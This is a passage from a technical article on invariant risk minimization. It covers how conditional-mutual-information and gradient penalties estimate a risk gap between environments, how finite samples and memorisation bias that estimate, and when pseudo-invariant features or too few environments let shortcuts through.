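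A large penalty weight magnifies these errors. If each classifier comes within ε of its lowest risk, the objective can be too high by at most $(1+\lambda)\varepsilon$ and too low by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. Lin and colleagues allow a wider margin in their proof, $(1+2\lambda)\varepsilon$ in either direction. In the coin example with λ = 30, the causal parent X₁ beats the pair (X₁, X₂) by 0.0484 nats. Errors in the two objectives can shrink this gap by up to 61ε, so the ranking is certain to hold only if every classifier comes within about 0.0008 nats of its optimum. Lin and colleagues' guarantee therefore limits λ from above as well as below. The upper limit is $\gamma/(4\varepsilon)-1/2$, where γ is the smallest reduction in uncertainty about the label that adding any feature produces.

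Li and colleagues describe their training objective as a "tractable lower bound" on the quantity they want to maximise,

$$J=I(Z;Y)-\lambda I(Y;E\mid Z)-\beta I(X;Z),$$

where β is the weight of the information bottleneck. Replacing each term with its trained estimate, and restoring the constant $H(Y)$, gives

$$\hat J=J-(1+\lambda)\,\varepsilon_{\text{pooled}}+\lambda\,\varepsilon_{\text{aware}}-\beta\kappa,$$

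where κ ≥ 0 is the amount by which their approximation overstates $I(X;Z)$. The errors in the pooled classifier and the bottleneck term lower the estimate, as a lower bound requires, but the error in the environment-aware classifier raises it. The description is therefore correct if that classifier is optimal for the current encoder, and otherwise only if

$$\lambda\,\varepsilon_{\text{aware}}\le(1+\lambda)\,\varepsilon_{\text{pooled}}+\beta\kappa.$$

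In the third row of the table, $\varepsilon_{\text{pooled}}$ is zero and $\varepsilon_{\text{aware}}$ is 0.0100. Without a bottleneck term, the supposed lower bound would exceed the true value by 0.0100λ. The bound may not hold while a network is still training.

### One gradient step instead of a second classifier

The second classifier adds cost, and adversarial training can be unstable. A shortcut is to ask how much the pooled classifier would improve in each environment if it took a single gradient step there. Start the head for environment e at the pooled parameters w and move it by a step of size η:

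$$w_e=w-\eta\,\nabla L_e(w).$$

A first-order Taylor expansion estimates the new risk from the slope at w:

$$L_e(w_e)\approx L_e(w)+\nabla L_e(w)\cdot(w_e-w)=L_e(w)-\eta\,\|\nabla L_e(w)\|^2.$$

Averaging the improvements over the environments gives an approximate risk gap that needs only the pooled classifier:

$$\sum_e p(e)\,\bigl[L_e(w)-L_e(w_e)\bigr]\approx\eta\sum_e p(e)\,\|\nabla L_e(w)\|^2.$$

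If the pooled classifier is optimal, its gradients average to zero across environments. The sum is then the variance of the gradient between environments, which Koyama and Yamaguchi used to approximate the divergence in their objective. If the pooled classifier is underfitted, the average gradient is not zero and adds to the sum, so this version also overstates the penalty.

Li, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck*, derive a penalty of this kind for a system in which a small device extracts features and sends them to a server for classification. To avoid training extra classifiers, they follow a blog post by Ferenc Huszár and assume that each environment's best classifier lies within a small, fixed distance of the pooled one. Their final formula contains the squared gradient norm, which this assumption alone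 doesn't produce. If the classifier can move a distance of at most d, the largest first-order improvement is $d\,\|\nabla L_e(w)\|$, without the square. The square appears when the distance grows with the gradient, as it does in a gradient step with a fixed step size η.

The squared gradient leads directly to the practical version of IRM. There the network's output Z already consists of log-odds, and the classifier is a single number w that multiplies them and always equals 1. The penalty for each environment is

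$$\bigl\|\nabla_{w}\,L_e(w\cdot Z)\bigr\|^2\quad\text{at } w=1.$$

IRM's practical penalty measures how much the loss in an environment would change if the classifier scaled its log-odds up or down. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) interprets it as a test of whether a scale of 1 is optimal. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains that the scale stays fixed at 1 and the penalty's gradient updates the encoder. The penalty is thus a one-step estimate of the risk gap, with an environment-aware classifier that can only rescale the pooled classifier's log-odds.

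Arjovsky and colleagues first considered using the distance between the pooled classifier and the best classifier for each environment as the penalty. For linear regression, they found that this distance jumps at the invariant solution and shrinks towards zero as the weight on the spurious feature grows without limit. They instead used a penalty based on the gradient, which is smooth and has neither problem, though it can still have several local minima.

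The risk gap depends only on the classifier's predictions, but the squared gradient used to approximate it also depends on the choice of parameter. In the coin example with Z = X₂, the pooled classifier's log-odds are ±1.735, and the gradient with respect to their multiplier w is +0.087 in one environment and −0.087 in the other. The squared gradient is 0.0075 in both, compared with a true gap of 0.0100. If the parameter is instead the size of the log-odds, the same classifier has a squared gradient of only 0.0025. Dividing the squared gradient by twice the curvature of the loss removes the dependence on the choice of parameter. Both versions then give about 0.0098, the value of the approximation $\delta^2/\bigl(2a(1-a)\bigr)$ for this example.

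Penalty weights therefore don't transfer between the two versions. Li, Shao and colleagues tried weights from 1,000 to 1,000,000 for their squared-gradient version, while Li and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 100 for the two-classifier version.

Restricting the classifier to a single multiplier loses more. For the pair (X₁, X₂), the best rescaling in each environment recovers only about 0.0053 of the 0.0085 nats. The environments differ mainly in how much to trust X₂ when the two features disagree, and rescaling can't change the confidence in those cases without also changing it when the features agree. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) adds that the squared gradient may stay small in the training environments and become large in new ones, so a network that extracts spurious features can still receive a small penalty. Any penalty that uses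 only training environments, including the exact risk gap, has part of this weakness.

Despite these drawbacks, the approximation is popular because it is simple. Lin and colleagues present their method as a game with one head per environment, but ran their experiments with squared gradients because they considered the game hard to optimise. Li and colleagues instead chose two classifiers because the gradient penalty was difficult to use with non-linear classifiers. A third option is to compare the environments' losses directly. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, argue that reducing the variance of the risk between environments also helps to lower $I(Y;E\mid Z)$.

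### Numerical labels

If the label is a number, such as a house price, researchers usually measure the squared error. The best prediction from Z is then the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z]$, and the best prediction from Z and E is $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z,E]$. The law of total variance gives the gap between their risks:

$$\min_f\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f(Z))^2\bigr]-\min_k\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-k(Z,E))^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z,E]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

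Suppose Z has mean 0 and variance 1 in two equally common environments, and Y rises by 1 per unit of Z in the first and by 2 in the second. The best pooled slope is 1.5, which is off by 0.5 in each environment, so the gap in mean squared error is 0.25. The game and the direction of its errors are the same as before. Lin and colleagues show that their classification guarantee also holds when the lowest squared-error risks replace the entropies.

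A zero squared-error gap is a weaker condition than zero $I(Y;E\mid Z)$. It means that the average label for each value of Z is the same in every environment, but the rest of the label's distribution may differ. For example, if Y equals Z plus noise, and the noise is twice as large in the second environment, the gap is zero although $I(Y;E\mid Z)$ is positive. A zero gap is therefore enough if only the average matters, but it doesn't ensure reliable error bars.

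### Predicting the environment instead

Conditional mutual information is symmetric in Y and E, so the same quantity has a second decomposition:

$$I(Y;E\mid Z)=H(E\mid Z)-H(E\mid Z,Y).$$

The penalty is measured with two classifiers that both predict the environment. One receives only the representation Z, and the other also receives the label. The penalty is zero if the label doesn't help to identify the environment once Z is known.

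For the shortcut X₂ in the coin example, Z alone carries no information about the environment, so the first classifier can do no better than random guessing, and its lowest risk is 0.6931 nats. The second classifier can also use whether X₂ matches the label. A match makes the second environment slightly more likely (53%), and a mismatch makes the first more likely (67%). Its lowest risk is 0.6832 nats, and the difference is again 0.0100.

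A representation can have a low penalty even if it contains information about the environment. In the beer example, a favourable smell sentence is more common in the second environment, so it gives some information about E. Its penalty is still zero because, once the sentence is known, the smell score gives no further information about E.

This version needs two networks in addition to the encoder and the classifier that predicts the label, and its estimate is no more reliable. Underfitting the first environment classifier makes the penalty look too large, and underfitting the second makes it look too small. Its advantage is greatest when there are few environments and the label is a number, because it takes the label as an input instead of modeling the label's distribution. In the example with unequal noise, a label far from Z is more likely to come from the noisier environment, so the second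 classifier detects the difference in noise that the squared error misses.

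## How reliable is the estimate with finite data and large networks?

The risk gap equals the penalty only if both classifiers reach their lowest possible risk over the whole population. In practice, researchers train them on a finite sample, and classifiers usually do better on that sample than on new data. The environment-aware classifier has more parameters to fit the sample, so its training loss falls further. A gap can therefore appear even when the environment adds no information about the label.

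### Sampling noise looks like a penalty

Suppose that the true penalty is zero and that the environment-aware classifier has k more parameters than the pooled one. Near its minimum, the average training loss over n examples is roughly a parabola in each extra parameter, with some curvature c. The correct value of an extra parameter is zero, but in a finite sample the slope at that point is not exactly zero. Under cross-entropy, the slope has a variance of c/n. Training moves the parameter to the bottom of the parabola, which lowers the loss by the squared slope divided by 2c. On average this is (c/n)/(2c), or 1/(2n), so with k extra parameters

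$$\mathbb{E}[\text{training gap}]\approx\frac{k}{2n}\quad\text{when } I(Y;E\mid Z)=0.$$

When a representation has 512 features and each of two environments has its own linear head, the second head adds 512 weights. With 10,000 training examples, noise alone then produces an expected gap of 512/20,000, or about 0.026 nats (0.037 bits). This is about three times the true penalty on the pair (X₁, X₂) in the coin example, which is 0.0085 nats (0.0123 bits). The expected gap falls below that penalty only beyond about 30,000 examples. For the coin example's two yes-or-no features, the second environment needs at most four extra probabilities, so the expected gap at 10,000 examples is a negligible 0.0002 nats.

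The offset grows with the number of dimensions in which Z varies and is almost zero for a constant Z, so it can change which representation has the lowest objective. Suppose the encoder outputs the causal parent X₁ along with 511 irrelevant features. At λ = 30, the noise adds about 0.77 nats to the objective, for a total of roughly 1.3 nats, while a constant Z scores 0.69. The penalty then pushes the encoder to drop features, whether or not they are shortcuts.

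Subtracting k/(2n) is a reasonable correction when n is much larger than the number of parameters. *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (2017) shows that when the number of features is a fixed fraction of n, below one half, the usual chi-square distribution for testing a single coefficient needs rescaling. k/(2n) is then no longer the right amount to subtract. When the fraction is above one half, a linear classifier can usually fit even random labels perfectly. Ten environments with 1,000 examples each would already put 512-feature heads above that threshold.

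Researchers can also measure the offset directly by shuffling the environment labels and refitting the environment-aware classifier. Shuffled labels carry no information, so any training gap that remains comes from overfitting.

### Held-out data reverse the error

On new data, the extra parameters do harm. Each one sits at the minimum for the training sample instead of the minimum for the population, which costs about 1/(2n) on average. The held-out gap is therefore too small by about as much as the training gap is too large:

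$$\mathbb{E}[\text{held-out gap}]\approx I(Y;E\mid Z)-\frac{k}{2n}.$$

If the 512 features carry the information in the pair, the held-out gap averages 0.0085 − 0.0256, or −0.017 nats. A ReLU sets this negative value to zero, so the shortcut is not penalized. Averaging the training and held-out gaps roughly cancels their offsets, but only when n is large compared with the number of parameters.

The held-out gap is also noisy. Even with two perfect classifiers, the difference between their losses on a single example of the pair has a standard deviation of 0.129 nats, about 15 times its mean. In a batch of 128, the size Li and colleagues used on rotated digits, the standard error is 0.011 nats, which is larger than the penalty. Training averages this noise over many batches, but checking a finished representation takes about 900 held-out examples before the expected gap is two standard errors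 above zero. For small penalties, the number of examples needed is roughly 8 divided by the penalty in nats. If X₂ agreed with the label 84% and 86% of the time instead of 80% and 90%, the check would take more than 20,000 examples.

### A network that memorises its data has no gap

Large networks can produce the opposite failure. A photograph contains enough incidental detail to identify it, so a large network can fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Since no cross-entropy loss is negative,

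$$L_{\text{pooled}}-L_{\text{aware}}\le L_{\text{pooled}}.$$

A network that gives every correct training label a probability of 0.999 has a loss of 0.001 nats, so its training gap is at most 0.001 nats, whichever features it uses. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* proves a similar bound for IRM's gradient penalty. If the training losses sum to at most δ, the squared gradient in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how fast the gradient can change.

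The vanishing gap matters more because interpolation, meaning a perfect fit to the training data, can rule out learning the right features, as *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves. In the paper's model, the label is +1 or −1, and the input is Gaussian noise in d dimensions plus two signals. The core signal always follows the label. The spurious signal follows it with a strength θ that depends on the environment. A classifier's robust error is its highest error rate as θ ranges from −1 to 1. For suitable signal strengths and a large enough d, any linear classifier learned from the two training environments has, with 99% probability, a robust error of at least one half if it separates the data with some margin, which is no better than guessing.

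In this model, an invariant classifier that fits the data perfectly exists, but no algorithm can reliably distinguish it from the many others that also fit. No penalty can therefore avoid this problem if the final classifier is linear and interpolates.

Wald and colleagues simulated this with 800 examples from an environment with θ = 1 and 100 from one with θ = 0. In low dimensions, IRM and four other methods had clearly better robust accuracy than ERM. As the dimension d grew, all of them reached perfect training accuracy and their advantage faded, until IRM was practically indistinguishable from ERM. The same happened on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. A penalty on the difference in false negative rates between backgrounds stopped working once the classifier had about 1,000 features, enough to fit the training set.

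### Similar environments make it worse

A small gap is harder to detect when the environments barely differ. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* tests this with linear regression on ten features, five that cause the label and five that are effects of it. Each environment has 1,000 examples and its own value of e, which sets the spread of the causes and the noise in the effects. The correct weight on each cause is 1. The table gives the average squared error in these weights over three runs, for IRM and for a version of IRM with extrapolated environments.

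| Values of e in training | IRM | IRM with extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.487 | 0.218 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.798 | 0.222 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.418 | 1.006 |

Setting all five weights to zero, which ignores the causes, would give an error of 1. With the most similar environments, IRM did worse than this and extrapolation only matched it. The runs varied widely, especially in the first row. More environments did not make up for a lack of variety. IRM's error was 1.179 with five environments between 0.1 and 0.5, but 0.679 with three between 0.1 and 1.

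*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* reaches a similar conclusion in theory. In its Gaussian model, the number of examples needed per environment is inversely proportional to the number of environments and to the square of their diversity, a measure of how differently they shift the spurious features. Doubling the number of environments therefore leaves the total number of examples unchanged, while doubling their diversity cuts it to a quarter. The result requires the environments to shift every spurious direction, since variation in one feature doesn't help identify another as spurious. As a rough check before training, the paper computes the range of each feature's correlation with the label across environments and reports the median over features.

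Even when there is enough data to identify the invariant feature, finding it may take too much computation. The same paper constructs problems with as few as two environments in which an exhaustive search finds the invariant feature from a moderate sample, but no efficient algorithm can. The proof assumes that a related sparse-recovery problem is hard, and it concerns worst cases.

### Remedies

The extrapolation in the table mixes the training environments with weights that sum to one but may be negative. In the coin example, X₂ agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so weights of 2 and −1 describe a third environment in which it agrees 70% of the time. Training then uses the mixture with the largest penalty. To make this possible, the method replaces the square of the average gradient with the average of the squared gradients, which is linear in the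 data distribution.

This substitute is no longer zero for the causal parent, because label noise gives individual examples a nonzero gradient even when the average gradient is zero. In the coin example, with weights no lower than −1, it is 0.23 for X₁ and 0.60 for the pair, so it still favours the cause. But shrinking all the log-odds towards zero also lowers it, as does memorisation. If the penalty is zero in every training environment, it is zero in every mixture.

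A second version penalises the variance of the new term between environments. On coloured digits, with a network of 11.7 million parameters, it reached 68.1% test accuracy, compared with 64.7% for IRM. In the last 50 epochs, IRM's training penalty was close to zero although its test accuracy was lower, as expected if it had overfitted the penalty. The evidence that network size caused this is weaker. IRM reached 65.7% with a network of 0.3 million parameters, and that one-point difference is within the variation between runs. The experiment also used data from the test environment to select models.

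Other remedies limit what the classifiers can fit. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* attributes IRM's effectiveness in large models to pruning, which removes most of a network's connections. Sparsity should also make the risk gap a more reliable estimate, because reducing the active features from 512 to 20 cuts the sampling offset from 0.026 to 0.001 nats.

*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) describes Bayesian IRM, which replaces each environment's single best classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers. The estimate from a small environment is then uncertain rather than falsely precise. In the extrapolation experiments, Bayesian IRM beat IRM by about two points on coloured digits and one on pictures in several styles, but lost by nearly two on photographs.

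Wald and colleagues apply the penalty to a small second stage instead of the large model. Their algorithm trains one classifier per environment on half of the data, and these classifiers may interpolate. It then uses the other half to learn how to combine the two outputs under an invariance constraint. The second stage fits only two numbers, so it can't memorise the data. Wald and colleagues prove that the method achieves a low robust error in the same setting in which interpolating classifiers fail. On Waterbirds, applying the penalty this way reduced the difference in false negative rates by 20% on average, whatever the number of features. That experiment used the full training set in both stages, so the benefit came from the small second stage and not from held-out data.

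### What no test can guarantee

A test that uses data to decide whether the penalty is zero should rarely raise a false alarm when Y and E are independent given Z, and should often detect dependence when it exists. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that these two aims conflict when Z is continuous. If a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every distribution in which Y and E are independent given Z, its probability of detecting any given dependence is also at most 5%, however large the sample. The result also holds when Y and E are discrete, as they are in classification.

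*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two strongly related variables that each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of a third, plus independent noise. If Y and E are the two variables and Z is the third, the true penalty is zero, because that digit of Z accounts for the whole relation between Y and E. But no realistic pooled classifier can read the thirtieth decimal, so E improves its predictions and the measured gap is positive. This is an extreme case of an underfitted pooled classifier. Shuffling the environment labels would not reveal the error, because shuffling also breaks the link between E and Z.

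He and colleagues argue that such adversarial cases do not explain why popular tests fail in practice. In the kernel-based tests they study, false alarms come from ordinary error in estimating how each of the two tested variables depends on the third. If those relations were known exactly, a valid test with power would exist. The accuracy of the risk gap also depends on this kind of estimate, namely how well the pooled classifier has learned $p(y\mid z)$.

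The impossibility disappears if Z has only a few distinct values, because one can test each value separately, or if the distributions of Y and E change smoothly with Z, though the smooth case still requires a lot of data. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2020) finds that with discrete Y and E and a single continuous feature, the smallest detectable departure from independence shrinks as $n^{-2/5}$, so halving it takes about 5.7 times as many examples.

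Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, considers a weaker standard, under which a test's false-alarm rate need only settle at the chosen level for each distribution as the sample grows. No test meeting this standard reliably detects every dependence, even with unlimited data, but one exists that eventually detects any dependence above a threshold fixed in advance. Lowering that threshold towards zero as data accumulate brings back false alarms.

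Training only requires the gap to guide the encoder, not to be a valid test of invariance. But a measured gap, whether zero or positive, cannot show whether a continuous representation Z is invariant unless we assume something about how smoothly the label's probabilities vary with Z. We make such an assumption implicitly when we choose a classifier.

### The training schedule

For their rotated-digit experiments, Li and colleagues report 5,000 training steps but no warm-up period and no update schedule for the environment-aware classifier. The objective gives some guidance on choosing these two settings.

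A warm-up trains the encoder without the penalty at first, because if λ is large from the start, the encoder may settle on a near-constant representation before it has found useful features. But during a long warm-up, a large network may memorise the training set and leave the penalty with nothing to measure. A sensible time to switch the penalty on is after the held-out loss has fallen substantially but before the training loss approaches zero. Dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ from then on prevents a sudden jump in the size of the encoder's updates without changing the optimum.

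One can check whether the environment-aware classifier is keeping up with the encoder by pausing the encoder during training and continuing to train the classifier. If the classifier's loss then falls by an amount comparable to the gap, the classifier needs more updates per encoder step. But many updates on the same small sample cause overfitting, so it helps to train the classifier on one part of the data and compute the encoder's update on another.

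### Choosing λ without a test environment

Accuracy on held-out data from the training environments is a poor guide for choosing λ, because shortcuts improve it. Yoshida and Naganuma found that, for IRM and its variants on coloured digits, accuracy in the new environment was negatively correlated with accuracy in the training environments. Selecting for training-environment accuracy would therefore favour models that rely on colour.

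Li and colleagues also use leave-one-environment-out validation. For each λ, they train without one environment, measure accuracy on it, and repeat for the others. This requires at least three environments, because with only one left in training the penalty is zero for every representation. The method detects only shortcuts that fail in one of the available environments. If the coin example had three environments in which X₂ agreed with the label 80%, 85% and 90% of the time, the pair would give higher accuracy than the causal parent's 75% in every omitted environment, and validation would lead to a λ too small to remove the shortcut.

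On rotated digits, the accuracy of Li and colleagues' three-layer classifiers hardly changed with λ, from 96.8% at λ = 1 to 97.3% at λ = 100. ERM reached 97.7% on the same benchmark, so the penalty had little to correct, and λ may still matter where shortcuts are strong.

Another way to choose λ is to train with increasing values, fit new classifiers to each finished representation, and take the smallest λ for which the corrected gap falls below a threshold fixed in advance. In the coin example, the threshold must be below 0.0085 nats to reject the pair. This procedure needs no test environment, but it can't detect a shortcut that is stable across the training environments.

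Raising λ further than necessary has a cost. *DivIL* (2025) describes "over-invariance", in which a strong invariance penalty also removes minor features that are truly stable. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, calculate when this happens in a simplified linear model. Let a be the strength of a feature's relation to the label, s its sensitivity to the environment, and μ the weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. For penalties with a quadratic effect on small weights, such as Koyama and Yamaguchi's gradient variance, the model drops the feature entirely once λ reaches

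$$\lambda_c=\frac{a^2/\mu-\mu}{s}.$$

With μ = 0.1, a shortcut with a = 0.8 and s = 4 disappears at λ = 1.6, while a weaker but more stable feature with a = 0.5 and s = 0.1 survives until λ = 24. Any λ in between removes only the shortcut. The formula shows why a usable range can exist, but we can't use it to choose λ in advance, because a finite set of training environments does not determine the true sensitivities without further assumptions, as Wang and colleagues note.

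## When does a zero penalty exclude shortcuts, and when does it let them through?

Under the assumptions above, the causal parents have zero penalty, but so do some representations that contain shortcuts. The conditions that exclude these representations are strict, and common kinds of data violate some of them.

### A guarantee for recorded environments

Lin and colleagues prove that the penalised objective selects exactly the causal parents if five requirements hold. Their encoder selects whole input features without combining them.

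- For any set of features, the classifiers come within ε of their lowest possible risk.
- Adding any feature to a set reduces the uncertainty about the label by at least γ.
- Additional features don't cancel a shortcut's penalty. Any set that includes the shortcut keeps at least a fraction δ of the penalty that the shortcut has alone, where δ is positive.
- The causal parents together have no penalty.
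- Each spurious feature alone has a penalty of at least C.

The original theorem is about environments that an algorithm infers from an auxiliary variable such as time or place. There, no possible split of the data may give the parents a penalty, and some split must give each spurious feature one. With recorded environments there is only one split, so both conditions apply to it. The guarantee then holds for any λ in the interval

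$$\frac{H(Y)+2\varepsilon}{\delta C-4\varepsilon}<\lambda<\frac{\gamma}{4\varepsilon}-\frac12.$$

The proof first compares the parents with a set that contains a shortcut. The shortcut set has a penalty of at least δC, so its objective is at least λδC even if it predicts the label perfectly. The parents have no penalty, so their objective is at most H(Y). The lower limit on λ makes λδC exceed H(Y), with some allowance for classifier error, so the parents have the lower objective. A set that merely lacks some of the parents may also have no penalty, but it predicts worse by at least γ. The upper limit keeps classifier errors from outweighing this difference.

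In the coin example, C is 0.0100 nats, δ is 0.86 and γ is 0.068. As ε approaches zero, the upper limit disappears and the lower limit approaches 0.6931/0.0085, or about 81, although any λ above 24.3 is enough. The lower limit is higher than necessary because the proof uses two crude bounds. The proof treats the pair (X₁, X₂) as a perfect predictor, although the pair leaves 0.3545 nats of uncertainty, and it treats X₁ as useless, although X₁ reduces the uncertainty from 0.6931 to 0.5623 nats. With the true values, the lower limit is 24.3.

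The classifiers also have to be extremely accurate. The lower limit stays below the upper one only if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma\,\delta C}{4H(Y)+2\delta C+4\gamma},$$

which is 0.00019 nats in this example. The paper states a looser ceiling, equal to about 0.0020 nats here, but it can't be right: at ε = 0.001 the lower limit is already 153 and the upper limit only 17.

Lin and colleagues also prove that the last two requirements are necessary, under the further assumption that two invariant features always form an invariant pair. In a simulation that illustrates the need for variation, each data point has a position in a square, and the shortcut's relation to the label changes along only one of the two coordinates. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 77.2% when the method inferred environments from that coordinate, but 16.8%, about the same as for ERM, when it used the other.

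The beer example fails the third requirement. The overall verdict has a penalty of 0.0012 nats on its own but zero when combined with the smell sentence, so δ would have to be zero. Checking each feature separately for a penalty is therefore not enough.

### Too few environments

An encoder that combines features has more ways to avoid the penalty. Suppose the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and one invariant feature has a mean equal to the label and a noise variance of 1. Two spurious features, S₁ and S₂, also have a noise variance of 1. When the label is +1, their means are 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second, and the signs flip when the label is −1.

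For a feature with mean ±m and variance v, the log-odds of the label are 2m/v times the feature's value. For S₁, this factor is 4 in the first environment and 2 in the second, so the penalty on S₁ is positive. It is also positive on S₂, by symmetry, and on the two together. But their sum has mean ±3 and variance 2 in both environments, so its factor is 3 in both and its penalty is zero.

The sum is a pseudo-invariant feature. Adding it to the invariant feature raises training accuracy from 84% to 99% without increasing the penalty, so the combination beats the invariant feature alone at every λ. If a test environment reverses the spurious means to −2 and −1, the combination's accuracy falls to 7%, while that of the invariant feature alone stays at 84%.

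Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that this is the normal case when environments are few. Their model has the same form, with any number of features, and the input is a linear mixture of them. To build a pseudo-invariant feature, one looks for a vector of weights p such that

$$p\cdot\mu_e=c\,\sigma_e^2\quad\text{in every training environment } e,$$

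where $\mu_e$ contains the spurious means, $\sigma_e^2$ is their noise variance and c is a constant. With $d_s$ spurious features and m environments, there are $d_s+1$ unknowns and m equations. A solution other than zero exists whenever m is at most $d_s$. With more environments than spurious features, only the zero solution remains, apart from degenerate cases, and any linear representation that satisfies the constraint is free of shortcuts.

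The result is about IRM, but the construction keeps the label's whole conditional distribution the same in every environment, so $I(Y;E\mid Z)$ is also zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a classifier using only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and still outperform the invariant one in training. In the example, the sum alone predicts the label correctly 98% of the time. High-dimensional data such as images probably have far more spurious features than there are environments available.

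*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* arrives at the same count for numerical labels. In its model, each spurious feature is a multiple of the label plus noise, and the vector of multiples, $\mu_e$, differs between environments. The condition concerns the matrix

$$F=\sum_{e<e'}(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})^\top.$$

If F has full rank, every combination of spurious features changes its relation to the label between at least two environments. Except in degenerate cases, the invariant features then span the only subspace of their dimension with zero penalty. The rank of F is at most the number of environments minus one, so full rank requires at least one more environment than there are spurious features. In the example with S₁ and S₂, the only difference between environments is (1, −1), so F has rank one and does not cover the direction S₁ + S₂. If $\mu_e$ is the same in every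 environment, no amount of data can identify the invariant features.

Full rank is sufficient but not always necessary. The same paper's simulations had 20 features, four of them invariant, and used four environments by default, while full rank would require 17. The share of invariant features among those selected was 20%, the same as guessing, when the environments differed little, and 100% when they differed strongly. These methods selected single features, so they could not form combinations like S₁ + S₂.

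Non-linear encoders can evade the penalty in another way. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one that first checks whether an input's spurious features lie in a region near those of a training environment. If they do, it outputs only the invariant features. Otherwise, it outputs all features. With hundreds of spurious features, almost all training data lie inside these regions. For 500 features and one choice of region size, their bound implies that at most one training point in six million lies outside. In a sufficiently different test environment, nearly all points lie outside, and the classifier behaves like one trained by ERM.

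The proof is for IRM's gradient penalty, but the conditional mutual information is also tiny, because with two classes a point outside the regions adds at most 0.693 nats and a point inside adds almost nothing. The theorem shows that such an encoder exists and scores well, but it doesn't show that training would find it. Even so, the encoder's existence means that a near-zero penalty alone can't guarantee in general that a flexible encoder excludes shortcuts.

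### Causes that leave nothing for the shortcut to add

More environments don't always help. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) calls invariant features fully informative if the rest of the input adds no information about the label once they are known, and partly informative otherwise. In the coin example, they are partly informative because the shortcut X₂ is a child of the label. They would be fully informative if X₂ copied the cause X₁ instead.

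Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Fake OOD Invariance*, read the penalties for the two kinds of graph from the rules of d-separation:

| Representation Z | Partly informative: X₁ → Y → X₂ ← E | Fully informative: Y ← X₁ → X₂ ← E |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | zero | zero |
| X₂ | positive | positive |
| X₁ and X₂ | positive | zero |

In the fully informative graph, X₁ blocks the only path between the shortcut X₂ and the label, so adding X₂ to X₁ changes neither the prediction nor the penalty. If the colour in the coin example copied X₁ at rates of 80% and 90%, the objective would be 0.5623 nats for both X₁ alone and the pair, for any λ. The penalty can still reject X₂ when it is used alone, but not when it is used with X₁.

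A tie can lead to errors on feature combinations absent from the training data, even though the ideal classifier ignores X₂ on every combination in that data. In a binary example by Ahuja and colleagues, the label always equals X₁, and the shortcut X₂ usually does too. A classifier that predicts 1 when X₁ + 0.5X₂ exceeds 0.75 gets all four combinations of 0 and 1 right, so it makes no error in any training environment, even if there are infinitely many. But if X₂ is 2 in a new environment while X₁ is 0, it gets the label wrong.

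Imperfect training can also break the tie in favour of the shortcut. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) describes the hypothesis that networks quickly learn a simple pattern that fits most examples and memorise the exceptions. Such a network can reach zero training error without learning the cause, and it then has almost no risk gap, like any network that memorises its data.

According to Ahuja and colleagues, photographs labelled by people usually belong to the fully informative case, because annotators look at the animal, not the grass. An exception is a photograph so blurred that the annotator has to guess from the background. Results on two versions of the coloured digits fit this distinction. IRM improved on ERM by 50% when random noise corrupted the labels before the colours were assigned, so that colour carried extra information. It did no better than ERM when the labels were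 uncorrupted. Success on the noisy version is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on ordinary photographs.

Chen and colleagues conclude from the d-separation rules that the partly informative graph can't account for pseudo-invariant features. That is true of the spurious features as a whole, but an encoder can also output functions of them, such as the sum of S₁ and S₂, which has zero penalty even though both are children of the label in a partly informative graph. D-separation identifies which variables in the graph are dependent, but it can't rule out cancellation in a feature the encoder constructs.

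### Causes that change their effect or are missing

The penalty can also reject the right features. In an example from *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, hospitals apply different diagnostic criteria, so the environment acts on the label directly (E → Y) and even the causal parents have a positive penalty. A positive penalty alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether the features are spurious or the environment affects the label directly.

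Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, give an example in which two features cause a numerical label:

$$Y=X_1+c(E)\,X_2+\text{noise}.$$

The sign c(E) is +1 in some environments and −1 in others, just as a phrase may be friendly in one community and hostile in another. A third feature is an effect of the label. Only X₁ is invariant across all environments, so a strict penalty removes the true cause X₂ along with the effect. If X₁, X₂ and the noise each have variance 1, predicting from X₁ gives a mean squared error of 2, while a model that also used X₂ and the sign would have an error of 1.

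When new data come from an environment whose sign is known, Choraria and colleagues recommend training only on environments with the same sign. X₂ is invariant within that group, and the penalty can still remove the effect. But the model no longer protects against environments where the sign differs.

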